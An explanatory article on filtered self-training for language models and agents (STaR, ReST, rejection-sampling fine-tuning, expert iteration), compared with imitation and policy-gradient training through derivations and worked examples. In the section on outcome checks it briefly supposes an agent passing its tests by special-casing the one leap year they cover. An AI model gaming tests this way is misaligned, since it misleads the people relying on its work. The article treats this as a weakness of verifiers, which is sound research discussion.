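# Training a model on its own successes: filtered self-training between imitation and reinforcement learning

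## Imitation, reinforcement learning and the case between them

In filtered self-training, a developer has a language model attempt a set of tasks, keeps the attempts that succeed, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. The method falls between two older ones, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy demonstrations that someone else produced. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, receives scores for them, and shifts toward those that scored well. Filtered self-training uses the loss function of imitation learning but chooses its data by results, as reinforcement learning does.

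Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) is asked to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Its first edit fixes the bug but breaks a test that used to pass. The agent runs the test suite, finds the failure, traces it to leap years and rewrites two lines. Now every test passes. Each of the three training methods would use this run differently.

In imitation, the developer would not use the agent's run, training instead on recordings of skilled programmers or of a stronger model. A skilled programmer might well have written the fix cleanly, in which case the recordings would not show a broken test being repaired. In filtered self-training, the developer keeps the run because it ended in success and trains the model to reproduce all of it, including the bad edit and the repair. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning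 for language models, also makes the run more likely, but by an amount that depends on how other attempts at the same bug turned out. It also makes attempts that ended with the test still broken less likely.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action or token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A trajectory is one complete attempt, with every action and every observation, such as the output of a test. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

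$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the chance of the starting situation, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the chance that the model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the last factor is the chance of the environment's response. Only the middle factor depends on $\theta$, so training can change what the agent types but not how the test suite responds to it.

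The outcome reward $R(\tau)$ is a score given only at the end, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it doesn't show which steps helped. The supervised loss is the negative log-probability the model gives to the tokens it is learning to reproduce, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the model learns most from the tokens it gave low probability.

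Imitation and filtered self-training both minimize this loss, but on different data. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a recent example of filtered self-training, an agent attempts each training task several times. For each task, the researchers keep up to eight attempts that completed it without a forbidden tool call, then fine-tune the model on them. They compute the loss only on the agent's own tokens, so the model does not learn to predict what its tools return.

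Imitation is weak on long tasks because one error can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it keeps making errors until the end. Suppose a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher encountered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, rather than the $T\epsilon$ one might expect. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes per run instead of 0.1. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and retrains on everything collected so far. The learner is thus trained on how to act after its own mistakes, but the expert must stay available throughout.

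Language models that learn from a stronger model's transcripts have the same problem, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The article compares them to a chess novice who studies a grandmaster's games, where the moves are excellent but occur in positions the novice will rarely reach. How much this hurts performance in practice is less clear. The $T^2\epsilon$ figure is a worst case, and a pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text in which people correct errors, so it probably has some ability to recover when it departs from the demonstrations.

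### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The basic rule for it, REINFORCE, comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In words: after each attempt, change the probability of every action taken, in proportion to how far the attempt's score lies above or below some reference score. In symbols, for a task with one reward at the end:

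$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(\tau) - b\bigr)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $b$ is the reference score, or baseline.

The justification starts from the expected reward, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, which is the quantity to maximize. Its gradient contains $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, which equals $p_\theta(\tau)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ by the chain rule, so the gradient is an average of $R(\tau)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over trajectories that the model samples. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. A developer can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled attempts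 without knowing how the environment works.

The REINFORCE update is the same as the supervised training update except for the factor in front. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) write that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained wrote the outputs. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had already argued in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* that this view applies to reinforcement learning in general, and that the hard part is getting good data.

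The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, weighted by how often the model takes each action, cancel out. The baseline makes the update less noisy, but it also changes the effect of an individual failure. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $b = 0$, a failed attempt has weight zero and does not change the model. With $b = 0.25$, it has weight −0.25, and the update makes its actions less likely. This negative weight is the failure penalty. The distinction is older than language models. Williams compares his rule, for 0/1 rewards and no baseline, to an existing "reward-inaction" scheme, and contrasts it with a "reward-penalty" scheme that also learns from failure.

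A good baseline has to come from somewhere. The standard method before 2024, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which dispenses with that network. The model answers the same question many times (64 in the original experiments), and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

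Suppose the agent attempts the date bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets only +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Lambert describes a variant that skips this division. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

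GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the successful run, it therefore reinforces the edit that broke the test as much as the repair, just as filtered self-training does. GRPO can make the bad edit less likely only through other attempts in which the same edit led to failure.

### Three differences that often travel together

A comparison between imitation and GRPO varies three things at once: who generated the data, whether it is selected by outcome, and whether the update makes failed outputs less likely.

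| Method | Who generated the data? | Do outcomes select it? | Are failures pushed down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person or another model | No | No |
| Filtered self-training | The model, as it was at the start of the round | Yes: keep or discard | No |
| Policy-gradient training with a baseline | The current model | Yes: by weight | Yes |

The boundaries are a bit less sharp than they appear in the table. Imitation can involve filtering too, since people who collect demonstrations often throw out bad ones. And because probabilities sum to one, making successes more likely makes everything else somewhat less likely. But filtered self-training doesn't directly push down the particular failures the model produced.

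The column on data sources is also a matter of degree. Data are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model. In each round of filtered self-training, the developer samples a batch, filters it and fine-tunes the model on it. Fine-tuning changes the model, so by the end of the round the batch comes from a slightly outdated version. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that training on older samples can increase forgetting, the loss of older skills during training on a new task. A model fine-tuned on outputs sampled once, from its initial version, forgot severely. Reinforcement learning, with fresh samples at every step, caused little forgetting, and supervised training on outputs saved during a reinforcement learning run also reduced it.

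Reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation because it trains on samples from the current model, according to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The paper tested this against another explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from negative examples, by comparing on-policy and off-policy methods, each with and without a push against bad outputs. One of the methods was positive-only training, a version of REINFORCE that samples from the current model but gives failures weight zero. It shifted the model about as little as GRPO did, and the on-policy methods kept old skills better whether or not they pushed failures down. This result doesn't settle how a model behaves after a mistake, where the failure penalty has a much more obvious role, but the design is the right one to copy.

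### Recovery and persistence

An error state is a point in a trajectory just after a mistake that the agent can still repair. The agent recovers if it goes on to succeed, and the recovery rate is the share of trajectories through an error state that end in success. The success rate can rise without any improvement in recovery. Suppose 60% of an agent's runs hit an error state, a third of those recover, and all the other runs succeed. The overall success rate is then 60%. If training halves the share of runs that hit an error state, the success rate rises to 80%, even though the recovery rate is still one third.

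Researchers have started to measure recovery directly. In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of video-game tasks for AI agents, a first error counts as recovered if the agent is back on track within its next ten decisions. Agents recovered in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). This standard is looser than finishing the task, and it depends on the length of the window. Deciding whether a mistake was still repairable is harder. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed coding trajectories step by step, applied a known correct repair at each cutoff point and reran the tests. The recoverable fraction was 7.6% for the coding agent and 87.4% for a set of telecom customer-service tasks, but the coding result changed a lot depending on how the researchers interpreted "repair". A raw recovery rate could therefore reflect the tasks more than the agent.

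Still, recovery seems worth isolating. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that in command-line coding runs, 92% of successful trajectories responded to at least one error signal while they could still recover, compared with 37% of failed ones. Some of that gap may exist because the successful runs had easier errors, but making an error did not distinguish the two groups.

Persistence means making another attempt after a failed one. Its natural measure is the chance that an agent tries again when success is still possible. The condition that success is still possible matters because only 18% of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* ended soon after success had become impossible. The rest mostly continued to no purpose, yet they would score well if we only counted attempts.

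*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which an agent's working environment was set up to reject two requests and then function normally, so that any agent that kept going could finish. In ten of 816 runs, the agent gave up and handed the problem back with an empty patch. Nine of those ten runs came from one model, Terra, which quit in nine of the 15 runs where the editor failed first and in none of the 87 where the command line failed first. Giving up seems more common when things have already gone wrong for other reasons. *Wink* (2026) examined cases where coding agents had failed to recover even after an automatic corrective message, and attributed 22% of them to the agent ending the task too early.

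A persistent agent can see that it has failed and has to choose to continue. This is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. In pass@k, someone outside restarts the agent for each attempt, and the agent has no memory of the last failure. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 20% success rate gives 83% at eight attempts.

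There is a decent case that selection alone should encourage recovery and persistence as strongly as policy-gradient training does. A run in which the model broke a test and repaired it goes into the training set whole, including the model's own mistake and recovery, which demonstrations lack. The doubt concerns failed runs. If the agent breaks the test and quits, filtered self-training discards the run, and nothing directly discourages quitting. GRPO lowers the probability of quitting at that point, provided another attempt in the group succeeded. But it applies the same per-token penalty to a run that tried four sensible repairs and ran out of time.

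## The methods that train on successful attempts

These methods share one loop: sample from a policy, find something in the samples that is better than the policy's average behavior, and train the model to imitate it. They differ mostly in how they find the better behavior, which affects what the model can learn. The oldest of them doesn't filter whole attempts.

### Expert iteration: a search finds the better move

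Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration and used it to train a neural network for the board game Hex. Their system has two players. The apprentice is a network that picks a move at a glance. The expert is a tree search, which plays out many continuations of a position (10,000 per move in most of their experiments) before it commits. One iteration has four steps:

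1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a set of positions.
2. In each position, the expert searches and records how strongly it favors each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those preferences, with an imitation loss.
4. The search takes in the new apprentice as a guide to promising moves, which makes the next expert stronger.

The last step, which improves the expert, is new. Without it, the version of the algorithm that pools data from all iterations reduces to DAgger, whose expert stays fixed. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Expert iteration also trained a better Hex network than REINFORCE did.

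*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly computes an improved version of the current policy and trains a network to match it. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, uses tree search to compute the improved policy.

The expert supplies a target in every position, including those where the player to move went on to lose, so an apprentice that blunders gets a better move to copy in that same position. Language models rarely have such an expert, because the space of possible sentences or commands is too large to search like a Hex board. The methods that followed mostly replaced the search with repeated sampling and a check on the final result. This is much easier to build, but the correction now applies to whole attempts, and a failed attempt doesn't show what to do instead. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) partly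 returns to the original approach by producing the traces for self-training with a tree search over reasoning steps, guided by a model that scores those steps.

### STaR and rationalization

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to reasoning in language models. It started with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), a large set of questions with known answers, and around ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In each round, the model writes one rationale (a chain of reasoning) and an answer for every question, always choosing its most probable next token. The researchers fine-tune on the rationales that end in the right answer, then use the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales. Each fine-tuning run starts from the original pre-trained model to avoid overfitting.

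In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore add a step they call rationalization. For each missed question, they include the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. If that rationale reaches the correct answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had worked it out unaided.

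Rationalization helped a lot on some tasks and very little on others. It raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% after one round, and it let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master each length before making progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. (The same model, fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, got 60.0%.) On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%.

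It is easy to see rationalization as a way of getting more successes into the filter, but it departs from outcome selection in an important way. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $r$ a rationale. If one samples from the model and keeps the successes, the surviving rationales follow

$$p(r \mid x, y^*) \propto p(r \mid x)\,p(y^* \mid x, r),$$

which is how the model reasons on the occasions when it gets the question right. Rationalization samples from $p(r \mid x, \text{hint})$ instead, which is what the model writes when it can already see the answer. The two would coincide if a hinted model perfectly reconstructed the reasoning that would have led it there. In practice it can write a justification, and a justification need not contain anything that would have produced the answer from the question alone.

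Zelikman and colleagues note that one could treat rationalization as an off-policy estimate of the reinforcement learning objective, with the hinted model as the source of samples. A proper estimate of that kind would multiply each rationale's contribution by the ratio

$$w(r) = \frac{p(r, y^* \mid x)}{p(r, y^* \mid x, \text{hint})}.$$

Averaged over hinted samples, this weight equals $p(y^* \mid x)$, the model's unaided chance of success, provided the hinted model always reaches $y^*$ and could produce any rationale that the unaided model could. For a question that the model solves one time in a thousand, the average weight should be 0.001, but STaR uses 1. This larger weight is why rationalization can teach things that selection can't, and why the policy-gradient justification doesn't apply to it.

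For the agent that broke a test while fixing how a program reads dates, rationalization would mean showing it the correct patch, asking for a debugging session that ends in that patch, and deleting the initial hint from the transcript. The agent might well go straight to the leap-year line before any test output had shown a problem there. A model trained on that session would learn to guess the right fix without evidence.

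Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* and found that it substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. They relied instead on sampling many attempts at moderate randomness. Zelikman and colleagues had seen the same problem when they sampled more randomly instead of rationalizing, and the resulting models were worse. The most likely explanation is that the two groups' models differed in strength. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, which solved about 3% of the grade-school problems when given worked examples, and when a model is that weak, a large share of its extra correct answers will be luck. Singh and colleagues used Google's much stronger PaLM 2.

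The device is still used, but at a different stage. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. To build the agent's initial training data, it takes action sequences already known to work and has a model write the reasoning for each action afterwards, given the rest of the sequence.

### Drawing many attempts per task

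Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped the loop and drew far more samples. Their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, runs for one round:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on human-written solutions to grade-school math problems.
2. Sample up to 100 solutions per problem from the result.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong answer, and also those with a wrong calculation, which a Python program detects.
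4. Where several solutions use the same list of equations, keep only one.
5. Add the survivors to the human-written data and fine-tune the pre-trained model on everything.

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model this raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

In the same month, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a looped version to machine translation. A learned reward model scores the translations, since they aren't simply right or wrong. In a "Grow" step, the current model translates the training sentences many times over, and its outputs join the original data. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the examples that score above a threshold. The threshold rises at each step (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the dataset gets smaller and better. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward,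 out of 100, rose from 70.9 for ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step. These scores come from the same type of reward model that did the filtering, so they probably overstate the gain in quality, but human raters also preferred the ReST translations to the supervised baseline.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, adapts ReST to tasks graded pass or fail. A rising threshold is pointless there, since any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same attempts. In each round, the latest model writes 32 solutions per problem for competition mathematics, or 64 for programming. The researchers keep at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the data, and fine-tune the base model on the result. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between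 two steps. The first estimates how a successful policy would distribute its outputs, given the current model, which ReST-EM does by filtering. The second fits the model to that estimate, which ReST-EM does by fine-tuning.

The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Who samples | Where fine-tuning starts | Attempts per task | Selection beyond the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues | Latest apprentice, with a search to improve its moves | From scratch, or with pooled data | 10,000 simulations per move | The search ranks individual moves |
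| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Latest model | Original model | One, plus one with a hint | None |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues | A fixed supervised model | Pre-trained model | Up to 100 | Correct calculations, no duplicates |
| ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues | Latest model | Previous model | Many | A learned score with a rising threshold |
| ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues | Latest model | Base model | 32 or 64 | At most ten successes per task |

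To test whether refreshing the sampling model helps, Singh and colleagues collected three times the usual number of solutions from the base model and trained on them in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3% on the mathematics test, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. This favors refreshing, but only slightly, and in the same paper they report that training on 4,000 questions did a bit worse than training on 2,000, which they attribute to variance between runs.

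They found that restarting each round of fine-tuning from the original model and continuing from the latest one gave similar results on the programming task, but restarting did substantially better on a different programming test. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model keeps more of its old skills when training changes it less. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *B-STAR* that restarting every time doesn't scale to large or growing datasets. They keep training the same model and draw new samples from it every 500 steps, which brings filtered self-training close to on-policy learning.

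More attempts per task help only as long as they differ from each other. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model found 53 correct solutions per problem among its 100 samples, but they contained only about five distinct lists of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model found 89 correct solutions but fewer than three distinct lists, and training on them did not improve its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Removing the duplicates made little difference to accuracy, so the model apparently learned from the variety. Repeated rounds tend to reduce this variety and to lose the harder problems.

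Training on a model's own solutions can also work better than training on the same number of human-written ones. Singh and colleagues took around 5,000 mathematics questions that their model had solved at least once and trained on either one human solution or one model solution for each. The model's own solutions gave better results, perhaps because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

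The name "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" also covers training on other models' solutions. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection fine-tuning as a procedure in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the candidate solutions. The filter is the same, but this is distillation, so the student may be learning from solutions it could never have produced itself. Even Yuan and colleagues got their best result for the small LLaMA model (49.3%) by pooling solutions from several models. A result reported for "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" is therefore evidence about self-training only if the model generated its own training data.

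### Current use

In reports from 2026, filtered training on successes is usually one stage of a longer process, often the stage right before reinforcement learning. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection-based fine-tuning this way for agents that shop on a simulated website, carry out household tasks in a text world and answer questions by searching. This order makes sense because GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, so the policy must already succeed some of the time.

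*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model for robots and other physical agents, puts the filter between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage turns a model with shallow reasoning into a decent reasoner. That reasoner then attempts a large pool of questions four times each, and the developers keep attempts that pass three tests:

- The final answer is correct by the same measure that served as the reward.
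- A language model acting as critic finds the reasoning coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the image.
- The surviving attempts at a question tend to agree with each other.

About a million examples remain. The developers fine-tune the pre-trained checkpoint on them, together with ordinary question-answer data, and run the second stage of reinforcement learning from there. They say they did not continue with the first reasoner because extending reasoning to many more questions through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and because reinforcement learning had left the model with a narrow range of outputs that mixed sound and spurious reasoning. Filtered training here cleans up the results of reinforcement learning and extends them to more questions. Because the data come from a descendant of the checkpoint being trained, the method falls somewhere between self-training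 and distillation.

*ReST-RL* (2025) uses a reward filter to choose starting points for reinforcement learning. The filter picks promising partial solutions, the model writes new continuations from them, and reinforcement learning trains the model using the continuations' scores. The model doesn't imitate the filtered text.

Filtered self-training can also produce a sizable gain in a large agent on its own. Xue and colleagues ran three rounds of it on OpenCUA-72B, an open computer-use model, leaving out their full recipe's initial training stage and its later stage of learning from failures. The success rate rose by 2.61 percentage points over the baseline after one round on 20,000 samples, by 6.79 after a second on 226,000, and by 8.12 after a third on a million. The second round continued from the first round's model, while the third went back to the original model and trained it on the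 pooled data from all three rounds. Because the amount of data grew more than tenfold after the first round, the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of scale.

Attempts use a lot of computation when each one occupies a virtual computer for dozens of steps, so Xue and colleagues vary the number per task. They set several possible numbers of attempts, each with a required success rate that falls as the number grows, and use the smallest number at which the agent meets the requirement. With made-up numbers, a task might get 8 attempts if at least three quarters of them succeed, 16 if at least half do, and 32 if at least a quarter do. Tasks that the agent has mastered get few attempts, and most of the computation goes to tasks where it succeeds only sometimes.

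### What a check on outcomes lets through

A filter on outcomes assumes that an attempt which ended well was a good attempt. How safe this is depends on how often a bad attempt ends well. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a fraction $s$ of its attempts and is then always right, and that otherwise it guesses and is right with probability $g$. The share of bad reasoning among the attempts that pass the filter is

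$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

On true-or-false questions, where $g = 0.5$, a model that reasons soundly half the time produces a training set in which one third of the reasoning is bad. If it reasons soundly only a tenth of the time, the share rises to 82%. With $g = 0.001$, as when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, the share is below 1% for both models. The filter is therefore least reliable on hard tasks with few possible answers, which are also the tasks where a developer is most tempted to draw more samples. Ten blind guesses at a five-way question include at least one correct answer 89% of the time.

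Zelikman and colleagues warned in the original STaR paper that tasks with a high chance of success by luck, such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they left open the problem of filtering these out. Poor rationales appeared even on their questions with five answer choices, where some rationales with correct answers merely asserted that the answer had whatever property the question asked for. Still, selection by outcome did improve the reasoning to some extent. Crowdworkers compared rationales from before and after training on questions the model had answered correctly both times, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later rationales higher. With 50 questions and 20 workers, this evidence is suggestive at best.

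The following year, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, tested what happens when the filter checks the reasoning too. They built a tool, LogicGuide, that connects a language model to a theorem prover. The model first restates the problem's assumptions in formal notation. Whenever it then starts a deduction, the tool restricts what it can write to conclusions that follow from those assumptions in one step. The experiment used LLaMA 13B on true-or-false puzzles, with 200 problems and two rounds of STaR, and compared three training sets:

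- **Ordinary solutions with correct answers.** Training on these gave no meaningful improvement.
- **Solutions written with the tool, with correct answers.** Accuracy went from 72% to 80% after one round. Some bad solutions still passed, since the model would at times make a few valid deductions and then guess.
- **Solutions written with the tool, with a certified derivation of the answer.** Accuracy reached up to 86%.

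The comparison between the last two isolates the effect of the filter, because the tool was available in both. The experiment was small and used a model that is now very old, in a domain where a program can certify reasoning. The certificate covers only the deductions, so a model that misstates an assumption can still validly derive a false conclusion, which happened in 1.6% of guided solutions in the paper's main tests. But the benefit did carry over to tasks without the tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5% on logic questions from real exams, 58.3% after training on 120 of its own correct solutions to the puzzles, and 65% when it had used LogicGuide to produce those solutions.

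Later work mostly uses a learned judge to approximate certification. Zeng and colleagues compared two checks. One used only the answer, and the other also used the lowest step score from a process reward model, which is trained to grade individual steps. The model's solutions grew steadily more alike over training with the answer check alone, but stayed varied when step scores were included. This benefit differs somewhat from the one in the logic experiment, and a learned grader can be wrong in ways that a theorem prover can't. The critic in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* is also a learned judge.

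It is less clear how much of this applies to agents. Random guesses almost never pass a good test suite, so $g$ is small for most programming tasks. But the agent with the date bug could pass its tests by special-casing the one leap year they include. Faulty checks can also let flawed attempts into the training data. Xue and colleagues generate a program to verify each task, compare its verdicts with those of a reward model, and inspect by hand the tasks where the two differ sharply.

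An agent can also succeed by luck when outcomes in its environment are random. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that keeping only high-scoring attempts in such an environment can favor risky behavior, because a lucky gamble looks the same as a sound plan. Translation doesn't have this randomness, but desktop software does. Xue and colleagues observe that the same actions can lead to different results because of delays and small differences in rendering. A click made before a window has finished loading will sometimes work, and the filter will then keep it.

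### Editing the successes

Even an attempt that succeeds for the right reasons usually contains steps that didn't help, and the model learns to reproduce those too. Xue and colleagues regard such steps as the main source of noise in successful runs. Agents they trained without removing these steps became fragile. Some produced conflicting actions for the same screen, and others clicked the same spot endlessly. They consider filtering out these steps a prerequisite for running more than one round, which is plausible, since a habit the filter misses in one round will appear more often in the next batch of samples.

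Their remedy is to have a judge model read each successful run and mask the redundant steps, so that the agent doesn't learn to produce them. Selection then no longer depends only on outcome. The task's verification program determines which runs count as successes, and the judge selects which parts of those runs the agent should imitate. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* also uses a criterion other than outcome, but applies it to whole runs, excluding those that contain forbidden tool calls.

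Xue and colleagues edit most heavily when a task is impossible and the agent should say so. They delete every intermediate action and keep only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. This prevents the agent from learning to take pointless actions on impossible tasks, but it also removes any record of what the agent tried before giving up.

Judging is harder when a run contains both a mistake and its repair. In the date-bug run, the judge could mask the bad edit and keep the repair, which would train the agent to fix the broken test without training it to break one. Or it could treat both the mistake and the repair as redundant, leaving an example much like a skilled programmer's demonstration, with no recovery in it.

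## When filtering and policy gradient give the same update

For a single update on fresh samples, filtered self-training and policy-gradient training with a baseline change the model in the same direction on average, and only the size of the step differs. This is true even though filtered self-training discards failed attempts, while policy-gradient training with a baseline makes them less likely.

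### The gradient identity

Take one task, which the current policy solves with probability $p$. Let $g(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the direction in parameter space that makes attempt $\tau$ more likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is simply $p$, so the derivation of REINFORCE gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\, g(\tau)\bigr].$$

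Filtered self-training minimizes the supervised loss $\ell$ on successful attempts, so its first step follows the average of $g$ over successes. Successes make up a fraction $p$ of all attempts. Averaging over them alone is therefore the same as averaging $R\,g$ over everything and dividing by $p$:

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(\tau) \mid R = 1\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,g]}{p} = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

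*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this identity for any task with a yes-or-no outcome, including tasks where the environment responds at random. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small mathematics model, derives the same result for a sampled batch. With two successes in eight attempts at the date bug, REINFORCE without a baseline adds up $g$ for the two successes and divides by eight. Filtered self-training divides the same sum by two, so its step is four times as long. With only one task, a developer could remove the difference by changing the learning rate.

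Failures still affect filtered training because they are missing from the data. Suppose the agent makes the bad edit in half of its attempts, and that it succeeds 20% of the time with the edit and 80% of the time without it. Half of all attempts succeed, but only 20% of the successes contain the bad edit. Training on the successes will therefore make the bad edit less likely, even though every training example that contains it succeeded.

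### What a baseline changes

Because probabilities sum to one, the directions $g$ cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The expected update $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,g]$ is therefore $\nabla_\theta\, p$ whether training leaves failures out ($b = 0$) or penalizes them ($b > 0$).

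The baseline does change how much of that update comes from each group of attempts. The average of $g$ is $\nabla p / p$ over successes and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over failures, since the two have to cancel overall. Successes occur with frequency $p$ and have weight $1-b$, while failures occur with frequency $1-p$ and have weight $-b$. Multiplying out,

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,g] = \underbrace{(1-b)\,\nabla p}_{\text{from successes}} + \underbrace{b\,\nabla p}_{\text{from failures}}.$$

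With the average reward as the baseline, $b = p$, so successes contribute $(1-p)\nabla p$ and failures contribute $p\,\nabla p$. Successes therefore supply 90% of the expected update on a hard task with $p = 0.1$, but only 10% on an easy task with $p = 0.9$, where failures supply the rest. This happens because when a model nearly always succeeds, its successes look like its ordinary behavior and their gradient directions mostly cancel, while its rare failures are more distinctive.

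A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose that after breaking the test, the agent can repair it, quit, or edit an unrelated file, and only the repair succeeds. Suppose also that the policy has a separate adjustable score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. For a step size of 1, the expected change in each score is as follows.

| | Repair | Quit | Unrelated edit |
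|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change with $b = 0$, all from successes | +0.160 | −0.100 | −0.060 |
| Change with $b = 0.2$, part from successes | +0.128 | −0.080 | −0.048 |
| Change with $b = 0.2$, part from failures | +0.032 | −0.020 | −0.012 |
| Change with $b = 0.2$, total | +0.160 | −0.100 | −0.060 |

Quitting becomes less likely in either case, even though no training example contains it when $b = 0$. In a real network the options share parameters, so an update that makes one success more likely can also make a similar failure more likely. Both methods have this side effect because their expected updates are the same in every parameter.

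The baseline does help by reducing noise. If $g$ has roughly the same length for every attempt, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to the average squared weight, which is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ with the average reward as the baseline. The baseline therefore reduces the variance by about 90% when $p = 0.9$, but only by about 10% when $p = 0.1$. Prignano and colleagues consider this variance reduction the main benefit of GRPO or PPO over online filtered fine-tuning in their setting.

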